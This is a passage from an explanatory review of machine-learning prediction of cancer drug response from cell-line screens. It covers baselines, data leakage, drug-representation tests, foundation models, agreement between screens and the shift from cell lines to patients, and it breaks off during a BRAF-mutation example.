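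On random pairs, predicting each drug's average gave an R-squared of 0.675, and the average-only baseline, which also uses each cell line's average, reached 0.736. Cell-line averages alone gave 0.060, and tissue averages only 0.025. An R-squared of 0.736 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.86, so DIPK's overall correlation of 0.91 was a modest improvement on a method with no molecular data. DIPK's correlation was only 0.56 per drug but 0.89 per cell line, as expected if the model mainly distinguishes strong drugs from weak ones.

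#### Unseen cell lines and tissues

On unseen cell lines, the test closest to a new patient, no model beat a tuned random forest. After the team subtracted the averages, the random forest explained 19% of the remaining variation, with a correlation of 0.43, and DIPK explained 11%. If predictions and responses both follow bell curves, a model with that correlation would pick the more sensitive of two cell lines about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

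Even the 19% may overstate how useful the model would be for guiding treatment. A new cell line has no known average, so the baseline here subtracts only the drug's average. The remaining variation still includes the cell line's general sensitivity to drugs, and part of a random forest's score can come from predicting that sensitivity from gene activity. That would help to predict whether a patient will respond to some drug, but not to choose between two drugs.

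Some of the unexplained variation is noise that no model could predict. *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* reports that, for nine drugs measured in both GDSC1 and GDSC2, the two sets of measurements correlate at 0.754 on average, with a range from 0.57 to 0.93. If the two screens are equally noisy, about three-quarters of the variation within a drug is reproducible. This is a rough estimate from a different screen, but it suggests that noise accounts for only a minority of the 81% that the random forest did not explain.

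The models had partly learned to recognise the tissue a cell line came from. When the team tested them on tissues left out of training, the random forest's correlation, with drug averages removed, fell from 0.43 to 0.29, and no model explained as much as 8% of the remaining variation. An oncologist already knows which organ a tumour comes from. DrEvalPy's documentation now lists each drug's average within a tissue as the strongest of its average-based baselines on unseen cell lines, which makes it harder for new models to beat than the drug's overall average.

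#### Unseen drugs and scrambled inputs

On unseen drugs, no model did significantly better than the average-only baseline, and R-squared was close to 0. The models had the drugs' chemical structures, but 545 drugs are a tiny sample of possible molecules, and small changes in a molecule can greatly alter its effect. Herbert, Chia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Monotherapy cancer drug-blind response prediction is limited to intraclass generalization* that such predictions can work, but only within a class of similar drugs.

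Bernett and colleagues tested which inputs mattered by scrambling one type of data at a time and retraining two models, DIPK and a random forest that uses several kinds of molecular data. Scrambling gene activity or drug structure lowered the scores considerably. Scrambling mutations, gene copy numbers or chemical marks on the DNA made little difference to the random forest, and scrambling gene-interaction data did not lower DIPK's scores. By contrast, Codicè and colleagues report that combining data types improved predictions in a 2014 contest of 44 models on unseen breast cancer cell lines.

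#### Other screens and patients' cells

The team then applied models trained on the second version of CTRP to other screens. For the first version of CTRP and for CCLE, the molecular profiles came from the same source as the training data, so only the drug experiments differed, but the correlations still fell considerably. They fell further on GDSC, whose gene-activity data were measured with a different technique. Tree ensembles held up best, perhaps because averaging many trees smooths out the quirks of a single screen.

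DrEval also includes two sets of patient-derived samples. One comes from tests of 166 drugs on fresh cells from 569 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, and the other from breast tumours grown in mice. Scores dropped even more on these than on the other cell-line screens, though some models beat the average-only baseline on the breast cancer samples. Gene activity in the breast cancer samples was measured with a different technique, so part of the drop there may come from the measurements rather than the biology.

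#### How far the limits matter

The DrEval paper covers only three published models, while *Paper published in Nature Communications*, a notice from a co-author's research group, BIONETS, counts more than 100 modelling papers in the field in 2025 alone. Bernett and colleagues explain that adapting other groups' code was often too laborious. The paper also includes no transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. DrEvalPy now has nine published models, including a transformer called PharmaFormer, so other researchers can check whether the pattern holds.

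The tuning method matters more because it favours the random forest. Bernett and colleagues used a grid search, which tries every combination from a short list of settings. This suits a random forest, which has few settings, better than a large neural network, which has many. The team accepts that poor settings may have affected their conclusions about deep learning. A well-tuned network might close the gap between 11% and 19%, or even reverse it.

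These limits do not affect the main point about scores. The R-squared of 0.736 comes from averages alone, so it does not depend on how many neural networks the team tested. The finding that the models fail on unseen drugs is also fairly secure, because they failed even though the split allows close chemical relatives of a test drug into the training data, which should have made the task easier.

The BIONETS notice overstates the evidence when it says of published models that "we found none that actually works". The team tested few of them, and the 11% that DIPK explained on unseen cell lines is small but real. In DILIS Lab's *Results for all_results*, the online report that accompanies DrEval, DIPK's difference from the drugs' averages on that test is statistically significant, but that of a neural network fed several kinds of molecular data is not.

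### Why 400,000 measurements are a small sample

The second version of CTRP has about 400,000 drug-response curves, but they come from 886 cell lines, each tested with hundreds of drugs. Testing more drugs on the same lines doesn't add more cancers, so a model that has to predict for a new cancer has learned from at most 886 examples of cancers. DrEval had a median of 430 cell lines per drug to score.

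Testing more drugs helps a little. Each one adds information about how the same cell lines behave, and combining results for two drugs with the same target can reduce measurement noise. But more drugs can't add a kind of tumour that is missing from the panel. Overfitting to so few cancers may be why large networks do no better than simpler models.

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting related measurements as if they were independent. It encourages oversized models and distorts comparisons between them. Each of DrEval's test parts holds about 23,600 measurements, but when models are tested on unseen cell lines, these come from only about 89 lines. If one model's margin over another depended only on the cell line and not on the drug, there would be about 89 independent comparisons. A statistical test that treated all 23,600 measurements as independent would then underestimate the uncertainty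 about 16-fold, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size and √(23,600/89) is about 16. Real margins would vary from drug to drug, so the underestimate would be smaller.

Bernett and colleagues avoid this by ranking the models by error in each of the ten parts, then testing whether the ranks differ more consistently than expected by chance. The sample size is therefore ten, not 23,600. This is much more cautious, but the ten results are not fully independent either, because any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their data.

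The same mistake can arise from the way a laboratory runs its screen. Huang (2026), in *Cell lines that share a well are not independent observations*, examined Tahoe-100M, a screen that treats about 50 cancer cell lines together in each well and records the gene activity of roughly 100 million single cells. The drug is added to the whole well, so anything peculiar to that well, such as a slight difference in handling, affects all the cell lines in it. Huang compared pairs of wells that had received no drug and found that the differences in the other cell lines between the two wells predicted a given line's difference with a median correlation of 0.70. If the lines were independent, their differences would not predict one another.

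This shared disturbance can be mistaken for a drug effect or for a model's skill. A common significance test that treats the cell lines in a well as separate samples found a difference between two untreated wells on 5 of 13 plates. Huang also retrained two published models that predict a cell line's response partly from measured responses in the same well. When the input came from a different well with the same drug and dose, their scores fell by about a quarter to a third. Tahoe-100M measures gene activity, not survival, so these figures don't apply to the usual drug screens. But PRISM also grows many cell lines together in each well, so anyone who uses it to test a model has reason to check whether the lines in a well drift together.

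## Whether reported gains survive stricter testing

Almost every paper that proposes a drug-response model reports that it beats older ones. Several groups have rerun such comparisons under stricter conditions, and most of the gains shrank. Some gains came from test data that had leaked into training. Others disappeared when the new model was compared with a well-tuned simple model or tested on data from a different laboratory. The models retain a modest ability to rank unseen cell lines by sensitivity, which is strongest for a few classes of drug.

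### Choosing genes before splitting the data

Because a screen has far more molecular measurements than cell lines, modellers often start by dropping the genes that seem unrelated to the drug. They then cross-validate the model by splitting the cell lines into, say, five parts and testing on each part in turn. If they pick the genes using all the cell lines before splitting them, the test is not independent, because the test lines have already influenced the choice of genes.

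Suppose a laboratory has 400 cell lines and 80,000 molecular features, none related to the drug. By chance, each feature will have some correlation with the response, typically about 0.05 in either direction, and roughly 3,600 features will pass a cutoff of 0.1. If the modeller selects these features using all 400 lines, they will also correlate with the response among the 80 lines set aside for testing, because those 80 helped to select them. Each correlation is weak, about 0.12 on average, but if the features are independent of one another, adding them together (after flipping the sign of those with a negative correlation) gives a prediction that correlates with the test lines' responses at about 0.99. If the modeller selects features from the 320 training lines only, the same method predicts nothing in the other 80.

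The activity of real genes is correlated, so there are fewer independent chance matches and the inflation is much smaller than it would be with independent genes. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a software package for detecting leakage, cites Ambroise and McLachlan, who wrote about this kind of selection bias in gene-activity studies as early as 2002. The problem extends well beyond biology. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted at least 294 studies in 17 fields affected by leakage. When they corrected it in forecasts of civil wars, the complex models no longer outperformed older statistical methods.

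For drug response, the main evidence is an audit by Amir Asiaee and colleagues, *Widespread data leakage inflates accuracy and corrupts biomarker discovery in cancer drug response prediction*, released in February 2026. *Tissue-aware elastic net decomposition reveals shared and lineage-specific drug response biomarkers* (Strauch, Azinfar and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, summarises the result. The audit confirmed leakage in 23 of 32 published methods, and those 23 had been cited more than 3,000 times in total. The errors included choosing genes before cross-validation, using the test set to decide when to stop training, and splitting cell line–drug pairs at random while claiming that the model works on new cell lines or drugs.

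A digest of new research, minddance-brief's *Today's Overview* (2026), reports that Asiaee's group analysed 265 drugs on 1,462 cell lines with and without the gene-selection leak. Removing the leak raised the mean squared error by 16.6% on average. An increase of that size would reduce the share of variation in drug response that a model appeared to explain from 30% to about 18%, or from 14% to nothing.

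The two procedures also selected different genes. On a scale from 0 for no genes in common to 1 for identical lists, their overlap averaged 0.18. The score is low partly because the leaky procedure kept five times as many genes, and a list of 10 genes that lies entirely within a list of 50 scores only 0.2. A clearer sign of disagreement is that the lists had no gene in common for 36% of the drugs. Both procedures found the drugs' known targets about equally often, so the extra genes are probably noise and not worth following up as possible markers.

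minddance-brief goes further and concludes that the published gains over elastic net, a standard form of regression, vanish once the leak is closed. The evidence for this is indirect. The false improvement from leakage is about as large as the gains that papers report, so leakage could explain those gains, but only a rerun of each model would show whether it does. The audit also measured the effect of this one error alone, and the others may add to it or matter less.

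Avoiding the error takes only extra computing time. Strauch and colleagues repeat the whole preparation for each of the five parts, using only the training lines. They drop features that barely vary, keep those whose correlation with the response exceeds 0.1, remove duplicates and put the rest on a common scale. They then apply the same choices to the held-out lines without using those lines' responses.

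### Choosing when to stop training

Leakage can also occur when modellers choose which version of a neural network to keep. A network learns by passing through the training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Scores on new data usually rise at first and then fall as the network begins to memorise coincidences, so modellers need to decide which epoch's version to keep. The sound method is to keep the version that does best on a separate third group of data, the validation set. If modellers instead keep the version that does best on the test set, the reported score tends to be too high because it was picked as the best of many.

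In *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, Taekyung Heo found that the public code of PASO, a neural network whose developers had reported a correlation of 0.745 on unseen drugs, used no validation set. The code checked the test score after every epoch and kept the version that scored best. Heo found the same practice in DeepCDR and DrugCell, two of the field's better-known models.

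Heo retrained PASO on its developers' ten splits of the data. With a proper validation set, the average correlation was about 0.51. Choosing the epoch on the test set added 0.04. Reporting the best of the ten splits instead of their average added another 0.20, bringing the correlation to 0.751, almost exactly the published figure. Most of the inflation therefore came from picking the best split, a cruder error than leakage. Each split tested only about 23 drugs, so chance could change the score substantially.

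These are pooled correlations, and on unseen drugs they mainly reflect how well a model predicts each new drug's potency. When Heo used the test set to choose the training epoch, the per-drug correlation changed by only 0.004, so this kind of leakage inflated the pooled correlation but barely affected how well the model ranked cell lines for each drug.

### Whether the drug's chemistry helps

Many newer models differ from older ones mainly in how they represent the drug. It is hard to tell from the original papers where the reported improvements come from, because the models differ in both their inputs and their architecture. Branson, Cutillas and Bessant (2025) investigated this in *Understanding the Sources of Performance in Deep Drug Response Models* by experimenting with several published networks reported to be state of the art. According to Heo, they found that removing the part of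 the network that processes the drug did not make predictions worse on unseen cell lines.

When only the cell lines are new, the model has already seen every drug in training, so the drug input only has to identify the drug. A name does that as well as a chemical structure.

Tran and Klau (2025), in *Drug response prediction*, tested whether TGSA, a network that earlier comparisons had ranked first, uses drug structures only to tell drugs apart. TGSA represents each drug as a graph of its atoms and each cell line as a network of interacting proteins, then links similar drugs and similar cell lines. They replaced the atom graphs with a plain label for each drug. On random pairs of 934 cell lines and 184 drugs from GDSC2, the typical error was 0.937 with the real structures and 0.935 with the labels.

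Tran and Klau also built a plain neural network with one hidden layer that predicts all 184 responses at once without any information about the drugs. Its error was 0.930, slightly better than TGSA's, and it trained in one to four hours instead of ten hours to three days. TGSA also did not beat the plain network on unseen cell lines, or a predictor that used only averages on unseen drugs. The comparison slightly favours the plain network, because they searched for its best settings on this dataset but ran TGSA with its developers' published settings.

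The cell lines' molecular data did little better. When Tran and Klau replaced them with labels, the plain network's error rose only from 0.930 to 0.970. They conclude that models learn "little to no meaningful biological or chemical information" from these datasets. Their results support the claim about chemistry, but a test on random pairs can't settle the claim about biology. Codicè and colleagues found that molecular data did help on unseen cell lines, where labels are useless.

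Heo tested a wider range of drug descriptions on GDSC2, using 233 drugs and 687 cell lines. The main model was ridge regression, which predicts response from a weighted sum of its inputs. With no information about the drug, it reached a per-drug correlation of 0.645 on unseen drugs. Adding chemical fingerprints, the drug's protein targets, or random numbers gave 0.646 in each case. Adding measured changes in gene activity after treatment also changed the correlation by only 0.001 on the 104 drugs that had such data.

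These ties are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method made them almost inevitable. In a weighted sum, the drug's description adds the same amount to the prediction for every cell line. If the model predicts −1, 0, 0 and 1 for four lines, adding 3 to each changes the predicted potency but not the differences between the lines. The per-drug correlation depends only on those differences, so even a very good description of the drug could not have helped much.

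Heo's second model, a transformer with 11.7 million parameters, is a fairer test because it can use a drug's description to change how it weighs each gene. Adding fingerprints raised its per-drug correlation by 0.008, while target lists and gene-activity changes brought no significant gain. The transformer had only about 200 drugs to learn from, so chemical information might still help with far more drugs. For the drugs now in public screens, though, evidence from several groups also suggests that drug descriptions add little, including the failure on unseen drugs that Bernett and colleagues reported.

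### How high a perfect model could score

Heo treats the average correlation between GDSC1 and GDSC2 for nine drugs, 0.754, as a ceiling for any model. By that standard, using each cell line's average response as the prediction scores 0.645, or 86% of the maximum, which leaves little for better models to gain.

The true ceiling is probably higher. Both screens contain noise, and it lowers the correlation between them. A perfect prediction contains no noise, so only the noise in the one screen it is scored against lowers its correlation. If the two screens are equally noisy, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the correlation between them:

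highest possible correlation = √0.754 ≈ 0.87

The average response of each cell line then reaches about 74% of the maximum, not 86%.

Tran and Klau found worse agreement among repeated experiments within GDSC2 itself, with average correlations of 0.563 for IC50 values and 0.468 for dose-response areas. One would expect repeats in a single screen to agree better than two versions of the screen run years apart, and the choice of drugs may explain why they did not. If a drug hardly affects any cell line, the differences between lines are mostly noise, and two experiments will disagree about them. The correlations that Tran and Klau averaged vary widely, as do those for Heo's nine drugs. Using 0.563 instead of 0.754 would lower the highest correlation a model could reach to about 0.75, which is still far above the roughly 0.3 that models reach on unseen cell lines.

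### Training on drugs that work the same way

Heo's most encouraging result came from giving 20 times more weight in training to drugs with the same mechanism of action as the test drug. A drug's mechanism of action is the way it attacks the cell. EGFR inhibitors, for example, block a growth-signal receptor.

| Mechanism of the test drug | Per-drug correlation, all training drugs weighted equally | Per-drug correlation, same-mechanism drugs weighted 20 times |
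|---|---|---|
| EGFR inhibitors | 0.425 | 0.655 |
| Drugs that block the ERK MAPK growth pathway | 0.427 | 0.673 |
| Drugs that block the PI3K/MTOR growth pathway | 0.610 | 0.703 |
| Drugs that trigger cell suicide (apoptosis) | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Drugs that damage DNA or block its repair | 0.742 | 0.747 |

Training only on drugs with the same mechanism helped even more. The correlation reached 0.799 for seven EGFR inhibitors and 0.723 for eleven drugs that target the ERK MAPK pathway. On CTRP, the same approach raised the correlation for eight EGFR inhibitors by 0.371.

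Heo's explanation for this is that a model trained on every drug at once mainly learns each cell line's general sensitivity to drugs. That is enough to predict response to drugs that damage DNA, but an EGFR inhibitor works best on cancers that depend on EGFR, and the other drugs obscure that pattern. Training on one mechanism at a time gives each mechanism its own weights, which ridge regression can't do when the mechanism is just another input.

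Herbert and colleagues concluded that predictions for new drugs hold only within a drug class. They kept 23 test drugs fixed and repeatedly retrained the model on different sets of 115 other drugs. They then analysed which drugs raised or lowered the score when included in training.

Heo's experiments tested the model on cell lines that were also in its training data, so it could use a line's responses to six EGFR inhibitors to predict its response to the seventh. A company developing another EGFR inhibitor would have such data, but a new patient has no record of responses to six similar drugs. Heo says that models could not rank cell lines missing from the training data, even when the drug was familiar. It is not yet known whether training by mechanism would help with such lines.

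Heo's other method, response matching, has the same limit. It needs some measurements of the new drug, finds known drugs with a similar pattern of responses, and uses their results for the remaining cell lines. With 50 measurements, the per-drug correlation on GDSC2 rose from 0.645 to 0.701. On fresh leukaemia cells from 520 patients, it rose from 0.453 to 0.521. With fewer than about 20 measurements, the method gave no improvement, and it failed on PRISM, whose many non-cancer drugs have no closely similar drugs in GDSC2.

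### Foundation models against a specialised network

Sada Del Real and colleagues compared four models on the same GDSC1 data, with 561 cell lines and 238 drugs. The first was SparseGO, their own neural network, whose connections follow a public catalogue of gene functions. The second and third were versions of DeepCDR, which represents the drug as a graph of atoms. One version used ordinary gene-activity data, and the other used cell descriptions produced by scFoundation. The fourth was the smallest version of TxGemma, whose only information about the cell line is its name and a short text. The table shows Spearman correlations averaged over five rounds of testing.

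| Model | Random pairs, all drugs pooled | Random pairs, per drug | Unseen cell lines, pooled | Unseen cell lines, per drug | Unseen drugs, pooled | Unseen drugs, per drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGO | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| TxGemma | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| DeepCDR with scFoundation | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| DeepCDR | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

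The foundation models barely improved predictions on unseen cell lines. scFoundation raised DeepCDR's per-drug correlation from 0.22 to 0.45 on random pairs, but only from 0.25 to 0.27 on unseen cell lines, a difference much smaller than the spread in the results. Training on 50 million single cells apparently did little to help the model predict which new cancers respond to a drug.

TxGemma did worst there, with a per-drug correlation of 0.13. Sada Del Real and colleagues attribute the low score to the text input, which carries little information that transfers to a new cell line. TxGemma may even have had an unfair advantage, since they list GDSC1 and GDSC2 as the source of its original response data. If the version they started from was trained on those responses, its training data already included some of the "unseen" cell lines and drugs.

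The team interprets TxGemma's lead over SparseGO on unseen drugs as a strength of foundation models. But the scores are 0.26 and 0.23, each with a spread of about 0.1, so the difference could easily be chance. SparseGO is ahead on the per-drug score. These tests are also weak evidence about larger foundation models, because the team used the 2-billion-parameter TxGemma and did not try the largest version, which has 27 billion.

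Some of SparseGO's large lead over the older DeepCDR in the comparison by Sada Del Real and colleagues comes from how the team ran DeepCDR. They gave it only gene activity, without the other molecular data it was designed for, and used default settings. Its pooled correlation on random pairs varied by 0.29 around an average of 0.54, which suggests that training sometimes failed. When Partin and colleagues retrained DeepCDR, using a validation set to decide when to stop, it came close to the best of their models, with an average R-squared of 0.752 on random pairs.

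Even SparseGO predicts response to most drugs poorly on unseen cell lines. Its correlation exceeded 0.5 for 71% of the drugs on random pairs but for only 3% on unseen cell lines. On unseen cell lines, the correlation was highest, at 0.58, for trametinib and refametinib, which target the ERK MAPK pathway, and lowest, near zero, for bortezomib and MG-132, which block the cell's machinery for breaking down proteins.

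### The dispute over whether screens agree

A model that passes every test on one drug screen may still have learned patterns specific to the laboratory that ran it. In 2013, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues reported in *Nature* that this was a serious concern after comparing CCLE with GDSC, then called the Cancer Genome Project (CGP). The two projects had tested 15 of the same drugs on many of the same cell lines. Their measurements of gene activity agreed well, but their drug responses often did not.

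The researchers who ran the two screens disputed this, and their own analysis found the datasets reasonably consistent. They argued, for example, that models built on each screen identified much the same predictive genes. Haibe-Kains's group replied in 2016, in *Assessment of pharmacogenomic agreement*, that shortcuts in the analysis had produced some of this consistency. One part of the analysis used GDSC's mutation data for both screens, which hid any disagreement between the laboratories about which cell lines carry a mutation.

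Later work has strengthened that objection. Tran and Klau found a correlation of only 0.180 between the mutations that GDSC2 and the Broad Institute's DepMap list for the same cell lines. Many current tests across screens take all their molecular profiles from one source, which hides this disagreement, so they measure only how well drug responses carry over. A hospital would have to supply its own profiles, and the disagreement between sources would return.

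Later work treats two screens as sharing part of their signal and differing in the rest. *Discordancy Partitioning for Validating Potentially Inconsistent Pharmacogenomic Studies* fits a model with one set of gene weights common to GDSC and CCLE and another set specific to one screen. The paper applies the model to the 15 shared drugs and marks those for which other groups had found reasonable agreement, defined as a correlation above 0.45. At a correlation of 0.45, one screen accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

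Agreement between drug screens is still moderate. Sada Del Real and colleagues recalculated the areas under the dose-response curves and found a correlation of around 0.6 between the GDSC screens and CTRP. They therefore consider it unsurprising that four published models trained on GDSC did much worse on CTRP.

### Training on one screen and testing on another

Partin and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind. They trained six neural networks and one tree ensemble on each of five screens (CCLE, CTRP, gCSI, GDSC1 and GDSC2), then tested every trained model on all five. They split each screen randomly ten times and trained a separate copy of each model on each split. They recalculated the areas under the dose-response curves with the same formula and dose range, and used the same molecular profiles throughout, so that the main difference between screens was the drug experiments.

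Within a single screen, the models performed similarly well. The neural network UNO had an average R-squared of 0.785, and the tree ensemble LightGBM had 0.765. These scores come from random splits of drug and cell-line pairs, so they depend heavily on the average response of each drug and cell line. Partin's team warns that the random splits may have inflated them.

Scores fell when models trained on one screen were tested on another, and the size of the drop depended heavily on the pair. The best results came from training on CTRP, the largest of the five screens. UNO trained on CTRP had an R-squared of 0.631 on CCLE and 0.44 on gCSI. When trained on gCSI and tested on CTRP, it had an R-squared of −1.41, which means its total squared error was 2.41 times that of always predicting CTRP's average response.

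A model can rank cell lines correctly and still have a negative R-squared. Suppose three cell lines have dose-response areas of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in the new screen, and the model predicts 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, but R-squared is −5 because every prediction is 0.2 too high. Some of the drop between screens may be a shift of this kind, which a laboratory could correct with a few measurements of its own. GDSC1 counted surviving cells with a different dye than the other four screens did, and Partin and colleagues think that such differences contributed to the drop.

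UNO tended to score higher when the training screen included more of the test screen's drugs. CTRP includes 12 of gCSI's 16 drugs, while gCSI includes only about 2% of CTRP's. Across all pairings, UNO's score had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of the test screen's drugs that were also in the training screen, and 0.83 with the share of its cell lines. These figures can't separate the two effects, because CTRP has both the most drugs and the most cell lines. They do fit the earlier evidence that models learn each drug's potency and predict poorly for drugs they have never seen.

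The test on another screen is therefore less strict than it looks. When the two screens share most of their drugs and cell lines, the model is mostly predicting a second measurement of responses it was trained on. A good score shows that the model did not just learn one laboratory's quirks, but not whether it can predict response in a new cancer. *PKIDB-informed molecular profiling improves reproducible prediction of cancer kinase-inhibitor response* (September 2026) has the same limitation. Its model, for drugs that block signalling enzymes, was trained on GDSC2 and tested on GDSC1, but only with drugs and cell lines that the two screens share. The paper does include a sensible baseline, a predictor that uses only the drug and the tissue.

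The ranking of models also changed between screens. When trained on CTRP, the network GraphDRP beat DeepCDR within that screen, with an R-squared of 0.855 against 0.811, but on gCSI it scored only 0.225 against DeepCDR's 0.401. With GDSC1 as the training screen, LightGBM averaged 0.338 on the other four screens and GraphDRP 0.228. A developer who chose a model by its results on one screen could easily pick the wrong one for another laboratory. Partin and colleagues tuned the models only lightly and warn against declaring any one superior.

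### The signal that remains

Separate analyses agree fairly well on how much models can learn about unseen cell lines. The per-drug correlation was 0.33 in work by Codicè's team and 0.34 for SparseGO, although they used different networks and different selections of GDSC data. The random forest that Bernett and colleagues tested on CTRP reached 0.43 after they removed each drug's average. Drug potency alone could not produce any of these correlations.

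Strauch and colleagues' results give an idea of how much a better model adds under stricter testing. Their model fits one set of gene weights for all cancers and another for each tissue. They train a separate model for each drug, so potency can't inflate the scores. With genes chosen inside each fold, its error was lower than that of a standard elastic net for 245 of 265 drugs, by 4.95% on average. This is less than a third of the 16.6% that leakage alone can produce. An error reduction of this size would raise the variation explained by a baseline from 18% to about 22%.

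Even this gain may be slightly too high. Strauch and colleagues appear to have chosen each model's settings by its error on the same five folds they used to report results. Their model had 72 possible combinations of settings and the elastic net had 12, so their model had more chances of a lucky fit. TG-LASSO, an earlier method that also uses tissue information, averaged 13.8% more error than the elastic net under the same rules.

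Some of the genes the model selects make biological sense. Nutlin-3a reactivates p53, a protein that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die. The model predicts resistance in cell lines with a mutated p53 gene, as expected, because the drug can't reactivate a broken protein. It predicts sensitivity to PLX-4720, which blocks mutated BRAF, in lines with a BRAF mutation. For ruxolitinib, it links the drug's target, JAK2, to response only in blood cancers.

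These successes are the exception. Even when Strauch and colleagues counted genes separately for each tissue, they found the known target among the reliably selected genes for only 23 of 220 drugs, compared with 19 for the elastic net. When Heo ranked single features by their correlation with response to five targeted drugs, only navitoclax had its target in the top ten. EGFR ranked 29,348th for the EGFR inhibitor afatinib, and most of the top features marked the tissue the cells came from.

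Mutations known to drive a cancer give some information about drug response. Cell lines with a mutated EGFR gene were more sensitive to the four EGFR inhibitors that Heo examined, but the groups overlapped heavily. If responses follow bell curves, a random mutant line would be more sensitive than a random line without the mutation about 60% of the time. On the same assumption, lines with a BRAF or KRAS mutation would be more sensitive to four drugs against the ERK MAPK pathway 72% to 76% of the time.

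Models can fail on tissues left out of their training data. When Strauch and colleagues left out whole tissues, their model's shared gene weights beat the elastic net on 59% of them, but clearly failed on skin. Many melanomas, a type of skin cancer, depend on a BRAF mutation and have a distinctive pattern of gene activity, which the model had stored in its weights for skin. Without skin lines in training, the shared weights did worse than the elastic net in 10 of 11 tests of drugs against the BRAF pathway, counting repeat tests of the same drug separately, with a median error 19.2% higher.

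## How patients' tumours differ from cell lines, and methods that try to correct for it

Strauch and colleagues' model did badly on melanoma when its training data contained no skin cells, even though the melanoma cells came from the same screen. A patient's tumour differs from the training data in more ways, because other cells surround the cancer, the body breaks down the drug, and doctors judge the result on scans. Differences between the data a model learns from and the data doctors would apply it to are called distribution shifts. Computation alone can correct some of these shifts, but others need new data.

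### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write X for a cancer's molecular profile and Y for its response to a drug, which is either "yes" or "no". P(X) is how common each profile is, P(Y) is how common each response is, and P(Y given X) is the chance of a response for a particular profile. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, set out the standard definitions:

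| What shifts | Usual name | Differs between cell lines and patients | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) |
| The outcome rates | Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) |
| The relation between input and outcome | Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X), in the strict definition |

When only the inputs shift, patients' tumours have different profiles from cell lines, but the same profile still leads to the same response, so a rule learned from cell lines can remain correct. The risk is that few or no cell lines resemble the patient's tumour, and the model has to extrapolate.

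Sometimes only the response rate differs between cell lines and patients, while responders look the same in both groups, as do non-responders. Suppose a marker appears in 80% of responders and 20% of non-responders. If half of the cell lines respond, a line with the marker has an 80% chance of responding. If only 10% of patients respond, a patient with the marker has a chance of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. A model trained on the cell lines would still rank patients correctly for this drug, because those with the marker are still more likely to respond. But it could compare two drugs wrongly, because it may overstate one drug's chances more than the other's. Someone who knows each drug's response rate from trials can correct for this.

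A shift in the relation between profile and response is the most serious kind, because it makes the learned rule wrong. Butler and colleagues note that several shifts usually occur at once in healthcare.

### Which biological differences cause which shift

The clearest difference between the inputs from patients and from cell lines is that a biopsy contains a mix of cells. Solid tumours contain fibroblasts (cells that build connective tissue), immune cells and blood vessels as well as cancer cells, as *Early Steps of Resistance to Targeted Therapies in Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* describes. Most laboratories measure gene activity across the whole sample. If a gene's activity is 10 in the cancer cells and 100 in the fibroblasts, a biopsy with 60% cancer cells and 40% fibroblasts gives 46. A model trained on pure cancer cells would treat 46 as the activity in the cancer cells, which is nearly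 five times the true value.

Cell lines adapt to years of growth in culture and keep changing, which also shifts the models' inputs. *The secret lives of cancer cell lines* summarises a comparison of 27 strains of MCF7, a widely used breast cancer line. Only 35% of the protein-altering mutations found in 447 genes were common to all the strains, and 29% appeared in just one. If a change in the cells alters both their molecular profile and their drug response, the relation between the two can still hold. But many models combine one laboratory's molecular profiles with another's drug responses, so the profile may describe a different strain from the one that received the drug.

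Variation among the cells of a tumour affects both a model's inputs and how those inputs relate to drug response. If one cell in ten resists a drug, the tumour's average profile can be close to that of a fully sensitive tumour, yet the tumour may regrow from the resistant cells. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues list this variation among the main differences between cell lines and tumours.

Earlier treatment lowers response rates, because cancer cells that survive one drug are often harder to kill with the next. It can also change how a tumour's molecular features relate to its response. In *Parallel Evolution under Chemotherapy Pressure in 29 Breast Cancer Cell Lines*, Tegze, Szállási and colleagues (2012) kept parallel populations of two breast cancer lines on doxorubicin or paclitaxel for 18 months. The populations became resistant through different mechanisms, so a model that has learned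 one mechanism may miss resistance that arose through another.

The remaining differences mainly change the relation:

- Surrounding tissue can protect a cancer cell from a drug that would kill it in a dish, as one of the cases below shows.
- Immune cells are absent from ordinary screens, so a cell line's response contains no information about an immune attack. Sada Del Real and colleagues point out that even patient-derived systems can lack a human immune component.
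- Drug levels rise and fall in a patient as the body absorbs and removes the drug, whereas a screen exposes cells to a set dose for days. The developers of CODE-AE, a correction method described below, named drug concentration and metabolism in the human body as their next challenge, according to Drug Target Review's *Novel AI model could accelerate drug discovery and precision medicine*.
- Drug combinations make it unclear which drug caused a patient's response. Geeleher, Cox and Huang (2014), in *Clinical drug response can be predicted using baseline gene expression levels*, used only patients who had received a single drug for this reason. They found just four public datasets that met this and their other conditions.

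Cell-line screens also measure a different outcome from clinical trials. Screens yield an IC50, whereas the trials that Geeleher and colleagues used measured how much of a breast tumour remained, how a blood cancer responded, or how many months passed before a lung cancer progressed. A drug that stops cells from dividing without killing them leaves fewer cells than in untreated wells, so the screen records an effect. On a patient's scan, the same drug may produce only stable disease, which is not counted as a response.

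### The same mutation in melanoma and colorectal cancer

Some cancers carry a mutation called V600E that leaves the protein BRAF switched on, so it keeps sending growth signals along the ERK MAPK pathway. The drug vemurafenib blocks the mutated protein. In a large trial cited in *Tumour micro-environment elicits innate resistance to RAF inhibitors through HGF secretion* (Straussman, Morikawa and colleagues, 2012), 48% of melanoma patients with a BRAF mutation responded to vemurafenib. Most colorectal cancers with the same mutation do not respond to a BRAF inhibitor alone.

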